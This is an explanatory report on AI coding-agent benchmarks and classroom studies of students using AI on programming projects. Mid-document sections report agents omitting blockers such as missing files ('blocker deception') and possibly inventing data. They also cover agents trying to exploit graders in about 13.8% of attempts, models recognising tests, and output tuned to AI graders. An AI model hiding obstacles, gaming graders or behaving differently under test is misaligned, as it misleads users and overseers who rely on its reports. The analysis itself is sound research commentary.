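A client can object to flaws that a test misses, because a test checks only what somebody thought of in advance. For a dashboard that shows how busy a company's servers are, a test can confirm that the totals are right and that the page loads. A client will also notice overlapping labels, colours that look alike and a chart that doesn't show what they need to know. If a client insists on eight such qualities, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, its work will pass a test of three of them 73% of the time but satisfy the client only 43% of the time.

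Some of the failures in 2025 were much cruder. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in about 46% of the unsuccessful projects, missing parts in about 36%, and damaged or unusable files in about 18%. Some projects had more than one of these problems. An agent can easily check whether a file opens, so the file problems should have been the easiest to eliminate.

The Remote Labor Index also sets a different standard, because the agent has to match a professional, whereas a program that passes its tests gets full marks even if an expert would have written a better one. If two equally good freelancers did the same projects and an evaluator compared their work with no ties allowed, each would win about half the time. If a third of the comparisons were ties, each would be rated at least as good as the other about 67% of the time. An agent as good as the freelancers might therefore score well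 below 100%, so 20.8% makes GPT-6 Astra look further from professional quality than it is.

The subjects also differ. Many of the freelance projects involve video, sound or three-dimensional design, where an agent has to judge how something looks or sounds. This difference must account for part of the gap between 65.5% on FrontierSWE v2 and 20.8% on freelance projects, but the published scores don't isolate its effect.

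A better comparison has people and tests judge the same work. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers of several SWE-bench programs would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions were badly written, and others broke something the tests didn't cover. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, but the result shows that a score can halve when people judge the work instead of tests, even on the same tasks.

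People can also be more lenient than tests. A client may be delighted with an unexpected design that fails a test because it doesn't use a particular file name.

Training may widen the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, based partly on users' mostly negative reactions, and he doesn't say how often this happens. If he is right, it would help explain why a model can score well on automatically graded benchmarks and still disappoint the person who asked for the work.

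### Obstacles that go unreported

A client relies on the agent to say what it couldn't do. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. In simulated workplace tasks, however, they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose a user asks for the scheduling tool and a report on three months of logs, but the file for March is missing. A careful agent would build the tool, analyse January and February, and state at the top of its summary that the March data was missing. An agent with this fault might analyse only those two months, or invent data for March, and still describe the job as finished. Because the program would run and the charts would look normal, the user might not notice the problem until somebody asked about March.

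This fault is particularly serious in a project. When ChatGPT fails to answer a conceptual question, the reader can see the whole answer, but after a project most users read only the summary and a few of the files. The Illinois gyroscope report misled its reader in a similar way by giving a settling time from a simulation that nobody had run.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the problem "blocker deception". The name suggests an intention to mislead, but the model could also omit obstacles because it tends to summarize what went well. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. If an instruction is enough to make the model mention an obstacle, the model had presumably already detected it. That suggests a fault in reporting, which should be easier to correct than a failure to detect obstacles. Users of other products may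 not get the same instructions.

The tests might also understate the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. A model that recognises a test may report more carefully during it than in ordinary work.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Most project benchmarks use material that was public before the test. The original programmers' solutions to many SWE-bench tasks are online, and Kaggle winners often publish their methods. Chan and colleagues found little evidence that GPT-4o did better on the contests most familiar to it. That result is from 2024, and newer models have been trained on more text.

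SWE-Bench Pro includes problems from private code to reduce the risk that a model has already seen the code. GPT-5 scored about 15% on 276 problems from companies' own programs, compared with about 23% on the public ones. It may have done better on the public problems because it had seen that code, or the companies' programs may have been harder to work with, perhaps because they had less documentation. Either way, the lower figure is probably the better guide to how GPT-5 would have done on a user's private project.

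An agent can also find the answer during the test. A repository, the folder that holds a program's code, usually includes a log of every change, and the log may contain the solution. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) therefore tests agents on an altered version of the official SWE-Bench Pro files. In *SWE-Marathon*, agents tried to exploit the grader or the test environment in 13.8% of their attempts, even though the tests had been reviewed to prevent this.

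GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software weaknesses. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen test material during training, so it built an internal version with material from June to August 2026.

Faulty tests, by contrast, lower scores. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had already checked for fairness. It had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory, which made those tasks too easy.

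These errors matter more as models improve. Suppose the tests for 10% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct solution. A model that scores 20% has solved 22% of the fair tasks, which is hardly different. A model that scores 80% has solved 89% of them, so its true failure rate is 11%, about half the 20% implied by its score.

### The software around the model

A language model needs other software, often called a scaffold, to act as an agent. The scaffold passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results, and selects what to keep when the conversation gets too long. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with three scaffolds on the same Kaggle contests. It won medals in 8.7% of them with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. AIDE is designed for this kind of contest and keeps looking for improvements, while the other two are more general and often stopped early.

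The model was the same each time, so its knowledge of machine learning can't explain the tenfold difference. A low project score from 2024 may therefore reflect the scaffold as much as the model. The number of attempts also affects scores. With eight attempts at each contest, o1-preview won a medal at least once in 34.1% of contests, about twice its rate with one attempt.

Safety software can also change a result. Anthropic automatically sends many questions about cybersecurity and biology from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, and its published scores generally include this effect. Newsroom America reports that Fable 5.2's result on Agents' Last Exam excludes nine tasks that involved a substitute model, so it shows what Fable 5.2 itself can do rather than what a customer would get.

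### How closely the tasks resemble coursework

MLE-bench is probably the closest to a university assignment. Its easier Kaggle contests take about as long as a week's homework, and many machine learning courses set a similar prediction contest with hidden test data. PaperBench resembles a project in a postgraduate research course, where students often try to reproduce a published result.

SWE-Bench Pro is less like a student project. Its tasks begin with a large program that professionals have developed for years, while most students begin with an empty folder or a few starter files, so they have less code to search through and more to design. Deng and Da also report that people checked every task and added enough information to make it solvable. In a student project, and even more in work for a client, finding out what the program should do is often a large part of the work.

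The Remote Labor Index resembles a final-year project for an outside company, at least in how people judge the result. But its projects mostly cover different subjects from a computer science or engineering degree, and the agents had only the brief and the files, whereas students can normally ask their client questions.

Teachers also grade things that these benchmarks mostly leave out, such as a report justifying the design or a conversation in which the student explains the code. They also give partial credit, so a student whose program failed one of forty tests could easily get an A.

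## Students and instructors using AI on real coursework

In benchmarks, the agent works without human help, whereas on real coursework a student or instructor chooses what to ask, checks the reply and asks again. This guidance can affect how good the product is, how much work people do and what the student learns, and an improvement in one doesn't guarantee an improvement in the others. For example, a student could do half as much work as a classmate and submit a better program, but understand it less well than the classmate understands theirs.

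### Questions on a topic the students hadn't learned

*Can Students without Prior Knowledge Use ChatGPT to Answer Test Questions?* (2023) describes several experiments in which computer engineering students used ChatGPT to answer old test questions before learning the topic. Each experiment compared the scores of 41 to 56 students using ChatGPT with those of 24 to 61 students from an earlier term, who had answered the same questions in a quiz or exam.

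The results are effect sizes, which normally means the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores:

d = (average with ChatGPT − average of the earlier students) / standard deviation

The effect sizes ranged from −2.55 to 1.23, depending on the type of question and its content, and the overall effect was −0.16. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student with ChatGPT beat about 44% of the earlier students overall, about 89% where the effect was 1.23, and fewer than 1% where it was −2.55.

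Students using ChatGPT did best on conceptual questions and on analysing code. They struggled to complete unfinished code and to answer questions with images, which ChatGPT couldn't accept until September 2023. Their results on writing code were inconsistent. These findings only partly fit a split between explaining and applying, because analysing a particular piece of code is an applied problem.

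The experiments compare a novice using ChatGPT with a student taking an ordinary test, so they don't show how much ChatGPT would help someone who already knows the subject. They also measure the quality of the answers rather than what the students learned by producing them.

An expert user can check ChatGPT's code, as a lecturer did in a case report from Vietnam, *Digital transformation in engineering education* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). In May 2023, the lecturer asked GPT-3.5 fifteen questions from an introductory course on embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices. The lecturer, who had taught the course for ten years, checked the code by reading it and, where the task required, running it on an electronic board.

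All six theory answers were clear and correct within the first two attempts, but only two of the nine answers to programming and hardware questions were. Six others were close but needed more prompting, and one, about measuring a signal, was misleading. After further prompting and some small edits to the code, all nine were right. With an expert in charge, the theory and practical questions therefore differed more in the human effort they required than in the quality of the final answers.

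The size of that gap is unclear, because Pham and colleagues don't report how many attempts or hours each answer took. The lecturer, who had left out questions that needed drawings, also knew what a correct answer looked like. A student who didn't know which values were realistic might have stopped at the misleading one.

### Faster programming and uncertain learning

Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver (2025), in *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming*, had 27 students complete two short assignments in C. One group used ChatGPT for the first assignment and the other used it for the second. The groups weren't random because the students had chosen their own class sections, but switching which group used ChatGPT reduces the effect of any difference in ability.

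Students worked much faster with ChatGPT, averaging 8 minutes compared with 40 without it on the first assignment, and 14 compared with 32 on the second. The evidence on quality is much less clear. Andleeb and colleagues report better code with ChatGPT on both assignments, but in their table of average marks for the second, the group without ChatGPT scored higher in four of five categories, including correctness.

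After each assignment, the students answered five questions on the concepts. One asked what this code prints:

`for(i = 0; i < 10; i++); printf("%d", i);`

The semicolon after the bracket ends the loop, so the program counts to 10 without printing anything and then prints 10 once, rather than the digits 0 to 9 that a hurried reader expects. Nobody in either group got this right.

On the second set of questions, the ChatGPT group gave 20 correct answers and the other group 14, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The results for the first set are inconsistent: according to the summary, understanding was weaker with ChatGPT, but in the table the ChatGPT group has more correct answers. The table also lists 14 correct answers to one question for a group of 13 students. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about what beginners learn with ChatGPT, though it is good evidence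 that ChatGPT saves them time.

Other controlled experiments have found that ChatGPT makes little difference to learning or productivity. In *Does ChatGPT Help With Introductory Programming?*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 56 students to draw a design for a program and then write it, some with GPT-3.5 and some without. Access to ChatGPT made no significant difference to their results on a closed-book test afterwards. *How Far Are We?* (2023) describes an experiment with 22 students, in which one group could use only ChatGPT and the other could use anything except generative AI. The tasks included debugging and tidying code, and the groups did not differ significantly in productivity or in confidence in their own ability.

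Such small experiments can easily miss a real effect. If the 22 students were split evenly, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it exceeded one standard deviation, a very large effect for a teaching method.

An average can also hide differences in how students use the tool. *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with ordinary online resources among 24 undergraduates. Students who relied on ChatGPT too much and students who hardly used it gained less knowledge. But the students chose how much to use it, so those who were already struggling may have relied on it more.

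Students' reports of their own success are weaker evidence. Ocay and Rodrigo randomly assigned 62 first-year students to write a Java program with windows and buttons, either with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT asked their instructors for less help and reported success more often. But reported success was not associated with the number of errors or how often students ran their code. A student may honestly report success because the window opened, without having tested every button.

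### An audio plug-in with and without AI

Projects are harder to study in a controlled experiment because they take so long. *Evaluating AI Coding Assistants in Audio DSP Education* (Gabrielli, Fioretti and Bergamino, 2026) reports such an experiment with eight students at an Italian university, who each built a software synthesizer as a final project. Three master's students and one doctoral student used GitHub Copilot, which mostly chose its underlying model automatically, and a matching group of four worked without AI. The results therefore apply to Copilot between January 2025 and February 2026, not to any version of ChatGPT.

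All eight synthesizers produced sound. The Copilot group scored higher for well-organised, readable code, but the two groups' scores overlapped on interpreting the instructions, choosing sensible ranges for the controls, and processing the sound.

Tidy code wasn't enough for the oscillators, which generate the synthesizer's basic tones. Digital audio can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so at 44,100 samples per second, an overtone at 25,000 Hz comes out as a false tone at 19,100 Hz. This error is called aliasing, and good synthesizers use special methods to suppress it. According to the students, Copilot always proposed a simple oscillator without these methods unless they asked for them.

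Two of the four students who used Copilot handed in oscillators with no protection against aliasing, as did two of the four who worked without AI. Another student asked Copilot about aliasing but didn't want the method it suggested, so the student gave it lecture notes on a different one, which it implemented correctly. The outcome seems to have depended on whether the student thought of the problem, not on whether they used AI.

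The doctoral student with Copilot spent far less time coding than the one without it, but more time debugging, because people take longer to understand code they didn't write. The master's students saved less time. Each group had only one doctoral student, so the difference between those two could reflect how they each work.

In an oral exam, both groups explained their synthesizers about equally well. This is encouraging evidence about learning, but the study's conditions favoured this result. The students knew that they would have to defend their work, that speed wouldn't affect their marks, and that they were taking part in a study. The graders could probably also recognise Copilot's neat formatting, and one instructor converted all the written comments into scores.

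### Larger apps from stronger models

*Amplifiers or Equalizers?* (Kataoka, Li and Matsuno, 2026) compared two years of the same software engineering course, in which each third-year student had five weeks to build an app of their choice. In 2024, 48 students mostly used the free version of ChatGPT with GPT-4o. In 2025, 46 students mostly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model.

The instructor measured each app in function points, which count movements of data. Adding a film to a list might count as three points: entering the title, storing it, and displaying a confirmation. The average app grew from 9.6 points to 30.1.

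Kataoka and colleagues argue that stronger models help most students but also widen the gap between them. The standard deviation of app size rose from 7.1 to 17.2, but it would have risen to about 22 if every app had grown in proportion to the average, so the apps became more alike relative to their size. Programming skill correlated only weakly with app size (0.16), which gives little reason to think the best programmers pulled ahead.

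Skill mattered more for reliability. Its correlation with the share of tests an app passed was 0.39, so skill accounts for about 15% of the variation. A weak programmer could build a large app with a model's help, but the app was more likely to contain faults.

The two classes differed in more than the model they used. The 2025 students had probably used AI for a year longer, and they had a paid plan with higher limits. Their apps were three times as large, a difference too large to dismiss, but a bigger app isn't necessarily better. Kataoka and colleagues didn't grade code quality or record how many hours the students worked.

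### A software engineering course in British Columbia

At the University of British Columbia in early 2025, 69 students worked in 18 groups, each developing a phone app and the server behind it. In *From Specifications to Implementation in the Gen-AI Era*, Wang, Beigi Rizi and colleagues analysed the groups' required reports on their AI use. Students could use any tool. All 18 groups used ChatGPT, and eight also used GitHub Copilot.

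The groups were mostly satisfied with AI for explaining concepts, such as how an unfamiliar programming language works, but mostly dissatisfied with it for generating code and other material. They complained that it used outdated libraries, wrote redundant functions and had a poor grasp of the project as a whole. One group asked ChatGPT how to get a user's current location and received a command that returns the phone's last known location. The app needed live positions to calculate distances, and the mistake delayed the group considerably.

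These opinions match the early ChatGPT test results, but the groups would have noticed faulty code more easily than faulty explanations. One group acknowledged it sometimes accepted wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues also compared grades with the groups' own estimates of how much they had relied on AI. They divided the groups at the average for each stage.

| Stage | Average reliance on AI | Grade, high-reliance groups | Grade, low-reliance groups |
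|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 26.7% | 75.7 | 70.2 |
| Implementation | 40.9% | 88.1 | 84.3 |
| Testing and code review | 47% | 79.6 | 81.2 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But with only 18 groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The estimates of reliance are also rough, since one group might count an hour of asking questions while another counts only copied code.

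The team concludes that allowing AI tools in such courses doesn't hinder learning, but this goes further than the evidence. The grades are for a group's product, so they don't measure what each of its four members understood. Every group also used AI for implementation and testing, so there is no comparison with students who worked without it.

### How much guidance one app needed

Every group in the course built a different app, so the course couldn't show how much the students' instructions mattered. In summer 2025, two of the teaching assistants, who had 4.5 and 2 years of industry experience, therefore built one app in four ways. The app, MovieSwipe, lets a group of friends vote on which film to watch. The teaching assistants used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so these results don't measure ChatGPT's performance.

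| Instructions to the AI | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A short description, with the whole app built at once | 1 hour | Didn't run; easier to start again than to repair |
| A list of features and a code structure, with the server built first | 5 hours | Didn't run; some functions missing |
| Detailed descriptions of 15 uses, built one feature at a time | 80 hours | Closer to the plan, but bloated and still faulty |
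| The same descriptions and a detailed design, built one component at a time | 40 hours | A working app with occasional faults |

More detail did not always prevent mistakes. In a variant of the second approach, any member of a group could start or stop a vote, although the instructions allowed only the group's owner to do this.

The third and fourth approaches shared 25 hours of preparation, which the developers spent mainly on writing down what should happen in each use of the app, including when something goes wrong. They then spent about 55 hours finding and fixing faults in the third version, but only 15 hours producing the fourth. Working in smaller pieces made it easier to find errors before other code depended on them. In the fourth approach, the AI wrote the code, but the developers still did the planning, which took more than half of their time.

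The 40-hour saving is probably overstated, because the developers had already run into many of the problems by the time they reached the last approach. The fourth version also needed better tests. Nobody built the app entirely by hand, so it's unclear whether the AI saved any time. The developers thought writing the code would have been easier than repairing the third version.

Both developers already knew how to specify and design software, so the experiment doesn't show what a student would learn from any of these approaches. Wang and colleagues estimate that students using AI well would need two to three times as long, or 80 to 120 hours.

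### Operating-system projects at Maryland

About half a year later, Bill Pugh and a colleague named Pete at the University of Maryland completed an existing set of course projects with a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5. In these projects, students extend the code of GeekOS, a small operating system for teaching. Pugh (2026) described the experience in a guest lecture to the operating systems class on 10 February.

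Claude typed all of the code, but the two men needed experience with the tool and had to guide it as it worked. Claude made mistakes and needed help understanding and fixing them. Pugh advised students to give a coding agent clear information about the task, access to compilers and automatic tests, and enough ways to check its own work. He said an agent with these will often get the task done.

Claude also found old concurrency bugs in the code the course had been giving to students. These errors depend on the timing of two activities. For example, if two processes each try to add 1 to a counter that stands at 5, and both read the 5 before either writes its answer, both write 6 and one addition is lost. The program may run correctly a thousand times before this happens, so ordinary tests can miss such a bug for years. Finding one takes the kind of careful analysis that early versions of ChatGPT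 seemed to lack.

On his first run through the projects, Pugh deliberately avoided learning much about the internals of operating systems, and he still finished them. A completed project therefore did not prove that its author had learned what it was meant to teach. Pugh contributed mainly by knowing how to direct an agent and recognise trouble, which a student can do without understanding, for example, how an operating system divides memory between programs.

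Pugh later used the same tool to learn, repeating the first project at least a dozen times and discussing the design of GeekOS with Claude at length. The staff then wrote instruction files to make Claude tutor the class, using the newer Opus 4.6. Pugh called this "an unstable alpha test" and warned students that they might miss important learning opportunities. They were still responsible for learning the material, and he asked them to share their session records so the staff could evaluate the approach.

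This is a personal account by two experienced users, with no count of hours, prompts or mistakes. It shows that people could complete these projects with Claude in early 2026, but not how many students could do so or how much help they would need. Nobody tested Pugh's knowledge before and after, so the claim that he learned little is his own impression, though a believable one because he was trying not to learn.

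### Coding agents in a small class at Brown

That spring, Brown University ran Agentic Studio, a course in which students who had taken at least one programming course built software with the agent Claude Code. The first project was the video game Tetris, in which blocks fall from the top of the screen. Claude could produce the ordinary game in seconds, but it began to make mistakes when the instructors asked for a version in which the blocks rise from the bottom, according to *Brown professors devise course to explore generative AI in computer science education* (2026).

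One student said that the upside-down game "kind of worked" but was full of small errors. Turning the game upside down resembles the rule changes that made GPT-4 fail at familiar tasks in 2023. It affects where a block starts, when it stops, and which way the remaining rows move after a full row disappears. An agent that changes only some of these produces a game that looks right for the first few moves.

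Another student found that the code often worked but was so badly organised that adding to it became steadily harder. This matters more in a project than in a single exercise, because students have to build on the previous week's work. The instructors responded with code reviews, in which students had to explain and defend their programs. In one exercise, they also ran every student's program against every other student's tests.

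Brown University's *For Visitors* (2026) lists the instructors' early findings from students' journals and other work. Most students adopted testing and design practices, but a majority worried that they didn't understand their own programs. Although an agent can write code in seconds, the later projects took longer than planned, partly because students reached the usage limits of their $20-a-month AI subscriptions.

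About 80 students applied for roughly 20 places, and everyone knew that the course was experimental. Such volunteers may be more interested in agents than most students, and more willing to persist when one fails. This makes their worry about understanding notable, but the worry is self-reported, not a test result. The course had no comparison group that wrote the same programs by hand, so it can't show whether using agents made students learn less, or by how much.

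Most of the students also feared that agents would reduce learning in introductory courses. In autumn 2026, Brown University began a pilot course for beginners that combines agents with writing programs by hand. The instructors kept the handwritten work because they think people learn what a program can and can't do by building one.
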